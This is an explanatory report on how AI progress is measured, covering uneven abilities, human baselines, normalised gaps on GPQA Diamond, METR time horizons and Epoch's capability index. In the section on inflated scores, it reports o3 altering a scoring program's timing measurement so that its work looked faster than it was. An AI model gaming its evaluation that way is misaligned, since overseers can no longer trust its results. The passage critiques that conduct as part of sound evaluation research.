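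Gans proves that good averages and surprising failures can go together, and that scaling alone leaves the gaps uneven. Gans's model takes the scattered knowledge as given and does not explain where it comes from. Some tasks would stay below a fixed standard, such as a bookkeeper's accuracy, only if some stretches of the line gained few known points however large AI models became. Gans mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the basic model. The reasons to expect it are the shortages of practice, data and commercial interest.

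Tests of real models give some evidence that abilities are uneven. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of language models for as many different, sensible ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The number of ideas varied much more from question to question for strong models than for weak ones. Some of this difference was inevitable, since a model that seldom has more than a few ideas cannot vary by much. Better evidence of unevenness is that even the strongest models ran out of ideas quickly on some questions. However, scores on this test and on a similar test of general creativity had a correlation of 0.76, so models that were good at one were usually good at the other.

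### Training as a limited budget

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) tries to explain why AI's abilities are uneven. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each step affects several abilities, some more than others. Shu and Wei calculate what share of a step's total effect goes to each ability. The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one ability leaves a smaller share for the others. When a model is trained to predict the next word, abilities that help with this get large shares, while those that hardly help, such as keeping to a long plan, get very small ones.

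They derive two main results from this. A budget concentrated on a few abilities leads to uneven gains, and spending more on one ability lowers the minimum gain that the theory guarantees for the others. They allow for an exception when abilities overlap. For example, practice at reading receipts might also help the shop's model to read delivery notes. Abilities can also interfere, so that training one makes another worse.

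Much of this follows almost directly from the assumptions, including that each ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the training budget. The result about uneven gains also requires abilities to respond about equally to training, a condition Shu and Wei do not state. If one ability improves twice as fast as another for the same amount of training, it can keep up on half the budget, and an uneven budget would then produce even abilities.

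The theory also leaves open how much abilities overlap. If they overlap a great deal, the theory is compatible with AI improving at nearly everything together. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but they propose tests. For instance, uneven shares early in training should predict later unevenness in abilities better than model size does. They acknowledge that there is no single right way to divide what a model can do into separate abilities, so two researchers could measure the same training run and get different answers.

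### A small experiment

In October 2026, Tsiokos's *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* reported an experiment small enough to check every answer. Tsiokos trained tiny neural networks of about 40,000 adjustable numbers each on an invented game. In each round, the network receives the positions of four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low one turns it off, and a middling one leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict. To predict well, it needs the total in slot 1 and some record of earlier rounds.

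Tsiokos then tested how easily a simple program could read the five totals from the network's internal activity. For slot 1, the program's accuracy rose from about 30% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the other slots, it fell from about 30% to 5–10%. Accuracy fell less with a more powerful program, so the other totals may still have been there in a form that was harder to read. When Tsiokos changed the game so that every slot mattered, all five totals became easy to read.

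The networks were excellent on average but failed badly in places. Their average error was far below that of a predictor that knew the current round perfectly but ignored the earlier ones. Yet on the worst sequences Tsiokos constructed, their probabilities were off by 25 percentage points, the same error as getting the switch backwards. Their misreadings of single rounds clustered near the totals where "low" becomes "middling" and "middling" becomes "high".

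Training on totals near these boundaries did not reliably fix the misreadings. Training the networks on the exact odds instead of single random outcomes cut misreadings from 58 to 2 in one network and from 328 to 1 in another, but raised them from 87 to 149 in a third. In a further experiment, Tsiokos took networks that could already calculate the totals and fed the results into the prediction, which reduced misreadings by a factor of between 1.3 and 17 with the same training data. Gaps in the data therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in this game, because a network can have the information it needs and fail to use it.

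The experiment shows that training on a final result can produce patchy knowledge of the steps that lead to it, and that a low average error can hide the gaps. Tsiokos used one kind of game and three networks per condition, and left open whether large language models behave the same way.

### Filling the holes

One reply is that developers fix weak spots once they notice them. They can collect failures that users report, gather more data of that kind and train on it. Gans shows that as a model grows, this becomes more worthwhile relative to adding more knowledge everywhere. Shu and Wei show that a neglected ability gets a share of the budget once developers add an objective for it. Computer vision and chess were weak spots that people later fixed.

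Later fixes may be harder, however. Gans assumes that developers fix the most obvious and frequent failures first and that later ones need data that are harder to get, much as Bar-Hillel found with machine translation. Tsiokos's results show that targeted practice sometimes fails even when the weak spot is known exactly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counters in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a system which needs a separate repair for each weakness is not a general learner. Some companies now exist to build environments in which AI models practise using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. Otherwise, developers will have to keep teaching them one skill at a time. A new shop assistant can learn the shop's odd filing system in a week without anyone building a simulated shop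 first. Patel is nevertheless "explosively bullish in the long term".

Patel's argument shows less about what developers expect than it seems. A company might sell Excel skills this year while expecting to have a model that learns better in three years, and the income could help pay for that model. But Patel is right that a model can do well at many skills without being able to learn a new one.

Developers could clear a list of unsolved tasks just by fixing known weaknesses, because the list contains only tasks that somebody has noticed. Those fixes would not prepare AI for a job that nobody has thought of yet. To find out whether progress is general, researchers could avoid training on some weaknesses and see whether they shrink as developers fix others. If they do not, how uneven AI's abilities remain will depend largely on how much each fix costs. That cost would fall if AI systems learned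 to write the training exercises and mark the answers themselves.

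## How AI is compared with people on a single test

Whether AI has matched people on a test depends as much on the human baseline as on the AI score, although the AI score usually gets more attention.

### How researchers make a human baseline

Researchers first have to decide which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and the result would be the share of them that the system outperforms. Such a sample suits a test of everyday reasoning, but not one of a trained skill such as bookkeeping.

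The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games for people and AI agents. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its makers tested ten members of the public on each game and kept only the games that people found easy, so people were bound to do well. This selection is reasonable for a benchmark meant to find things that people can do and AI cannot, but it doesn't show how common such things are.

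Human scores also depend on how hard people try. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a baseline from 424 online workers, who earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question. The researchers discarded the answers of people who failed attention checks, which catch workers who are not reading but do little to make anyone persist with a difficult question. GPQA, a science test, offered large bonuses for correct answers, and people from outside the relevant field spent more than half an hour on each question.

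The online workers could also search the web and use AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Many people now work this way, so the comparison may be realistic, but the "human" score then partly reflects help from AI.

Finally, researchers have to turn many people's answers into one number. They can use the average score, the best person's score or the score of a pooled answer, such as a majority vote. If five bookkeepers each have a 70% chance of sorting a receipt correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. *ARC-AGI-3* ranks the people who finished a level by how few moves they needed and uses the result of someone near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. It leaves out people who gave up, which makes the baseline harder to beat.

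AI developers can choose how many attempts a model gets at each problem. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition for school students when it had one attempt at each. It solved 83% by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked the answer from 1,000 attempts. A fair comparison with one student sitting the paper once would use the 74%.

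Human baselines taken from existing records can also be misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) took its baseline from an online course on shipping dangerous goods. The course platform did not record scores below 75%, which the researchers estimated made up about a fifth of all scores. Allowing for the missing scores lowered the baseline from 87.7% to 83.8%. The researchers could not correct for the advantage people had from taking the test straight after reading the course material.

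### What published baselines leave out

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests in which a system answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of people behind it. One report stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers have no way to find out.

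They then measured how much the missing details matter. People answered two-choice questions about 960 pictures. Some saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and others looked for as long as they liked. Some read the question before seeing the picture and others read it afterwards. Average accuracy ranged from 66.9% for people who glimpsed the picture before reading the question to 81.0% for people who read the question first and had no time limit. On one benchmark, the difference was 24 points.

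Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who had only an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six beat people who had read the question first and had unlimited time. The glimpse is clearly an unfair basis for comparison. But even among people with unlimited time, reading the question first raised accuracy by about five points, and a benchmark's description could easily omit whether people did so.

The problem also affects tests that don't involve pictures. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of human baselines across AI testing. The review found small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models tested on different questions, and results with no estimate of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many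 people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI system's. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why.

### The normalised gap

A gap of 20 points means different things on different tests, partly because guessing earns different amounts. Someone who knows nothing will average 50% on a true-or-false test and 25% on a test with four options. The normalised gap allows for this:

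normalised gap = (human score − AI score) / (human score − chance score)

The normalised gap is 1 when the AI system does no better than chance, 0 when it matches people and negative when it does better than them. Researchers who train AI to play video games often use the human-normalised score, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) defines as (AI score − random score) / (human score − random score). When people do better than random play, this score is 1 minus the normalised gap.

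Kang and colleagues' results show why it helps to subtract chance. They tested 192 of their questions both with two answer options and with the original set of up to five. Among people who knew the question and had unlimited time, accuracy was 73.6% with two options and 57.8% with the original set. Random guessing would score 50% with two options and about 25% with the original set. People covered 47% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two options and 44% with the original set, so most of the drop in accuracy came from fewer lucky guesses.

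### A worked example: GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in these fields wrote its questions to be "Google-proof", meaning that a web search is not enough to answer them. Its Diamond subset contains 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

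OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions in 2024. They scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. GPT-4 had scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of 87.7% for its model o3, which Willison recorded in a live blog. The normalised gaps are:

GPT-4: (70 − 39) / (70 − 25) = 31 / 45 ≈ 0.69

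o3: (70 − 87.7) / (70 − 25) = −17.7 / 45 ≈ −0.39

In about a year, AI went from less than a third of the way between guessing and expert performance to well past the experts.

All these scores should come from the same 198 questions, but GPT-4's 39% may not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists it under Diamond, but OpenAI gives it for GPQA without naming a subset. OpenAI's 2024 results are definitely for Diamond. In those, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 50.6%, a gap of 0.43, and o1 scored 77.3%, a gap of −0.16. AI therefore overtook these experts whether or not the 39% is for Diamond.

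The expert baseline is a bigger problem. The experts who checked GPQA's questions scored 65% on the full set, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. *USA* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives the full-set figure of 65% as the expert baseline for Diamond. The next table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It uses o1's score of 73.2% from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a set of results from a company that tests models itself.

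| Expert baseline | Gap for GPT-4 (39%) | Gap for o1 (73.2%) | Gap for o3 (87.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (full set) | 0.65 | −0.21 | −0.57 |
| 70% (Diamond, OpenAI's experts) | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.39 |
| 74% (full set, mistakes discounted) | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.28 |

GPT-4 is far behind the experts and o3 is far ahead of them on all three baselines, but o1 is ahead on two and just behind on the third. The 70% is the best of the three for Diamond because it was measured on the Diamond questions. The original experts' score would not be a fair baseline, since their correct answers determined which questions went into the subset. The source of the 70% is in some doubt, because Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of an open collection of AI tests, gives 69.7% as the expert score but credits the original GPQA paper.

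The AI score can vary even more. Inspect Evals reports 65.2% for GPT-5.1 on Diamond, while Vals AI reports 86.6%. The normalised gap is 0.11 with the first figure and −0.37 with the second, so the same model is either behind the experts or far ahead of them. The scores probably differ because the model reasoned much less before each answer in the Inspect run, which finished all 198 questions in about two minutes.

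By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's list had scored 95.45%, which gives a gap of −0.57. A perfect score would lower the gap only to −0.67. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the test is saturated.

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* sets human performance at 0 and the first AI score on each test at −100, so a system's position depends on which AI score came first. On Diamond, o3 would be at +57 if GPT-4's 39% were the first score, but at +91 for the same answers if GPT-4o's 50.6% were. No formula can correct for a weak human baseline. On Atari video games, the usual human baseline is far below the best players, so *GDI* (2021) calls it misleading to claim superhuman performance based on it.

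### Why a high score may overstate ability

A system's training data may include the test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench tests whether models can repair faults in real software. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models had to name the faulty file from only a description of the fault. They succeeded far more often for the software projects in SWE-bench than for other projects. This suggests memorization, although the models may have been familiar with those projects without having been trained on the test itself.

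Testing AI on newly written questions avoids most of the contamination problem. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems were written for the event, and the model worked within the time limit for human contestants. So contamination cannot explain all of AI's progress, though it may inflate many scores.

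The answer key to a test is sometimes wrong. Margondai and colleagues report that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, has errors in the answers to about 6.5% of its questions. Somebody who knew every correct answer would score about 93.5%, and a model that scored higher would have to be reproducing some of the errors. The key to Humanity's Last Exam may be much worse. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that researchers at FutureHouse, a non-profit, found that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Wrong keys can exaggerate a system's ability, but they can also hide it by marking correct answers as wrong.

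A system can also score well by taking a shortcut. Gabor describes a test in which o3 had to speed up a piece of software and changed how the scoring program measured time, so the software appeared faster than it was. On SWE-bench, some tasks revealed the solution, and some checks were too weak to catch an incorrect fix. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that these two flaws together inflated success rates severalfold. Developers can correct such flaws once they find them, but earlier scores may reflect little more than a system's skill at finding loopholes.

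Lastly, a test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Psychologists call how well a test measures its intended ability construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that low construct validity can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics test correlated more strongly with reading scores than with scores on other mathematics tests, the test would probably be measuring reading.

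V\*, a benchmark about fine details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, on questions with two options, where guessing would score about 50%. They could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on the screen. On one question, 13 of 14 models of the most common type were right, compared with at most two in five people. The human score under these conditions depended heavily on the display, so beating it would be poor evidence of superhuman vision.

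### Measuring AI against all of humanity

"Above the average expert" and "above the average adult" each compare AI with a single point in the range of human ability. Romero and colleagues propose to use the whole range. They would place each question on a scale according to the share of the world's population, *p*, that could answer it:

level = −log_B(*p*)

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. The best 1% and the best 0.1% of people are a full level apart on this logarithmic scale, but less than a point apart on a percentile scale.

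To build the scales, Romero and colleagues began with questions that large groups of people had already answered, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. A language model rated how much each question demanded of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. It also estimated how many people worldwide would answer correctly, working from the tested group's results and allowing for age, schooling and how much adults forget after leaving school. The researchers then adjusted the base of each ability's scale so that the same level would be equally rare in logic and in biology.

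With such a scale, researchers could say that a system reasons at a level that one person in a hundred reaches but knows facts at a level that one in ten thousand reaches. Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in other abilities. The scale would also outlast any one benchmark, because researchers could add new questions when the old ones became too easy.

The weak point of the estimate is extrapolating from the people tested to the whole world. Romero and colleagues checked this step by having language models predict the results of a full sample from those of one subgroup, and their best method made small errors. But everyone in those samples had taken one of the tests. Nobody has comparable results for the many adults who never would, so the extrapolation to them remains unchecked. At the top of the scale, with a base of 10, only one person in 100,000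 could answer a level-5 question, so an ordinary sample would contain no such person.

Two related projects on the forum LessWrong have tried to put people and AI on shared scales. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a separate analysis of Romero and colleagues' data, concludes that this is feasible. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows how sparse the data is, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. People without special skills have mostly taken tests that are easy for humans, so few results connect the ordinary person's place on the scale with the expert's.

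### When few people can check the answers

Classic benchmarks consisted of short, easily graded written questions that experts answered better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls this design obsolete and suggests dropping one of its features at a time, for example by using pictures or much longer tasks. The hardest feature to drop is the experts' advantage over AI, because the people who set the test may no longer know the answers.

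*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for a situation in which people cannot reliably write questions hard enough to separate the best models, or judge a whole answer. They may still be able to judge one alleged mistake in an answer. For example, checking a 50-page proof might take months, while checking whether line 12 follows from line 11 might take an hour.

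In one method, a model writes a question and answers it. If another model finds a real fault in either, the question is thrown out. Otherwise, a second model tries to answer the question, and the model that wrote it looks for a specific error in the new answer, for example by finding a counterexample. A panel of other models judges the objection, and people decide when the panel disagrees. An answer counts as correct unless it is proved wrong.

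A proven error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives criticism may still contain an error that every critic missed. This is most likely when the models share a blind spot. The method also needs a subject in which mistakes can be clearly identified, such as mathematics or programming. It would be little use for judging how well a shop assistant had calmed an angry customer.

Marro and colleagues tested the method on eight models in mathematics. The rankings were stable and agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks. They stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which is encouraging because future judges may be much less able than the systems they judge.

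However, the method only ranks models against one another. No people answer the questions, so there is no human score from which to calculate a gap. On questions that people cannot answer at all, they would score no better than chance, and the formula would divide by zero.

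## How many tests are combined into one trend

A single test can track AI progress for only a few years before models saturate it, as they have GPQA Diamond. To track progress for longer, researchers have to combine tests of very different difficulty. METR measures each task's difficulty in hours of human work, while Epoch AI estimates it from AI models' scores. Two other groups, one at Google DeepMind, divide intelligence into ten abilities and measure each separately.

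### Difficulty in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one programmer finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. An AI agent then attempts the same task, usually six times, and a program checks the results.

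METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If *p* is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

More capable agents have a higher α, and a higher β means that success falls off more steeply as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). A hypothetical agent with α = 3 and β = 0.5 would have a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. Its chance of success would be 62% on tasks half that long and 38% on tasks twice that long.

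The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are for newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. Somebody who knew the project well might do a "two-hour" task much faster. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several powers of ten.

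An agent with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the same pattern. When a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve. Running a failed task again will therefore usually produce another failure.

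### How fast the horizon doubles

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. It then had doubling times from both sets:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
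| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

About half of the difference between the old doubling time of seven months and the newer one of 131 days, or 4.3 months, comes from leaving out the years before 2023, when progress was slower. The other half comes from changing the tasks. People often treat the whole difference as a speed-up. On the revised set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these rates, so recalculating them might give somewhat different results.

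The doubling time has dropped on both sets of tasks, so the revision alone does not explain the recent speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* puts the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets, because they can then no longer increase spending on it so quickly.

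The human times are less reliable than the smooth curve suggests. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in these times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

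The doubling time is more reliable because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, however. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

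Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship instead, they found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted success better on tasks it had not been fitted to. They don't dispute that growth has been exponential, but a model's horizon could rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes without the model having become much more capable.

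For other kinds of work, the time a task takes people may not predict at all whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time hardly predicted which video-understanding tasks AI could do. They also cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Too few long tasks

The measure is least reliable for the best models, which matter most for judging how far AI still has to go. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated how long the other tasks take.

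When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its horizon lies somewhere beyond the set, which has too few long tasks to locate it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It came out two and a half months after the previous leader, Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra did not take the exact figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but took the result as a sign that the forecast was much too low.

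In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A stronger model could therefore have a much longer horizon without METR being able to tell.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend, but based this partly on information from Anthropic.

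In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It relied mainly on one strong result in a task about training a small language model quickly and, again, on what Anthropic had told it. The judgement may well be right, but it is based on far fewer test results than a curve fitted to 228 tasks.

METR published its newest general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at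 tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

A person can grade an argument quickly. If models fail at this but complete software tasks that would take a person days, then length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI, and a single time horizon cannot describe both kinds of work. The new long tasks also don't fully solve the problem of knowing how long tasks take people, because METR has estimated their times.

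### What a horizon means when mistakes are costly

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so it matters how the horizon shrinks at higher success rates. A simple way to work this out is to assume that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

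and the longest task it can do at a success rate of *p* is

*t* = *h* × log *p* / log(1/2)

For a model with a 16-hour horizon, requiring an 80% success rate shortens the horizon to 16 × 0.322 ≈ 5.2 hours, and requiring 99% shortens it to 16 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes. The same model could therefore be described as able to do tasks that take two working days or only 14 minutes, depending on the success rate required.

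METR also publishes 80% horizons, and they are shorter than this calculation predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the figures for two models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, compared with the 44 minutes that a constant failure rate would give. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, compared with a predicted 30. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon and the same ratio as GPT-5 would have an 80% horizon of about 2.9 hours, rather than the predicted 5.2.

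The constant failure rate overestimates how often models succeed at short tasks because it assumes that mistakes are random, and random mistakes are rare in a short task. But an agent that cannot do a certain kind of task will fail at it however short it is, and such tasks lower the success rate even on short tasks. This is what one would expect if the models' abilities are uneven.

METR doesn't give a time horizon at 99% reliability. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could ruin the result, since one faulty task in a hundred would bring a perfect agent down to 99%. Extending GPT-5's logistic curve that far gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives two minutes. Both figures are extrapolations, and they show only that a horizon for highly reliable work depends almost entirely on the curve chosen.

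An employer can also use a model with a lower success rate if its work is easy to check. A model that writes working programs 50% of the time may be worth using if the employer can run tests to find the failures. The success rate must be far higher for tax returns that the shop owner signs without reading.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7 doublings, which is about 30 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and 49 months if it doubles every seven. The wait is longer for anyone who needs more reliable work:

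| Success rate | Horizon now | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 4.3 months | Months to 2,000 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 30 | 49 |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 37 | 60 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 56 | 92 |

The table uses a constant failure rate and assumes the horizon grows equally fast at every success rate. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher rates. If the leading model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, the 50% row gives a date between November 2028 and June 2030. With the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024, the wait would be about 20 months.

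The starting point is almost as uncertain as the speed. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings. At the faster rate, that range alone moves the date by about 16 months.

The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data, since the longest tasks in METR's revised set take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. There might be another flat stretch, where a model that can do a week's work can do a month's almost as easily, or a steep one, perhaps where a job requires learning from weeks of experience.

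A 2,000-hour horizon would also be more than most jobs require. METR counts work as one long task only if it cannot easily be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A bookkeeper's year is mostly such short tasks. An AI system with a horizon of a few days might do most of them, if it were reliable enough and somebody supplied the context that the bookkeeper carries from one month to the next. Writing a large computer system from scratch is closer to a true year-long task, because each decision constrains later ones.

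### One scale for models and tests

Epoch AI does not need human times. Its researchers infer how hard a test is from which AI models do well on it, a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks in this way into a single scale. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index it built from mathematics tests. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

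σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted results are as close as possible to the real ones.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model gets 50% on a receipt-sorting test, and a new model gets 50% on a much harder auditing test. A third model, released between them, took both tests and got 88% on receipts and 12% on auditing. If every *a* is 1 and we set the receipt test's difficulty at 0, the old model has ability 0 and the third model has ability 2, since σ(2) is 88%. The auditing test then has difficulty 4, because σ(2 − 4) is 12%, and the new model has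 ability 4. The new model should therefore get about 98% on the receipt test, which it never took.

In this example, the comparison depends entirely on the third model. If its developer had trained it specifically on receipts and its general ability were really 1, the auditing test would have difficulty 3 and the new model would have ability 3. A real index uses many overlapping tests, so one such model distorts the results much less. But if developers train all their models for the same popular benchmarks, the errors will be in the same direction and more data will not remove them.

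The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while reducing each *a* to match. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its mathematics index, so that the numbers resemble those of its main index. A score of 140 is halfway between those two models, but it doesn't show whether a model is above or below a person.

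Researchers could add people to the index as test-takers. In the example, bookkeepers who got 94% on the receipts would be at 2.75, between the third model and the new one. But the same bookkeepers might get hardly anything right on a programming test, which would put them far lower. The index works tolerably for AI models to the extent that models that do well on one test also do well on the others. People, however, specialise, and few have taken the tests that separate today's best models. So a common scale can show how quickly AI is improving, but it cannot by itself show that AI is catching up with people.

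METR can give its results in hours, but only for tasks that people have been timed doing. Epoch AI can use almost any benchmark, but its units mean little to an outsider, which Nguyen and Fithian see as a trade-off of combining many benchmarks. The two methods are more similar than they look, however. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability on METR's tasks without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much more capable AI has become at these tasks, even if "four minutes" and "fifteen minutes" should not be taken literally.

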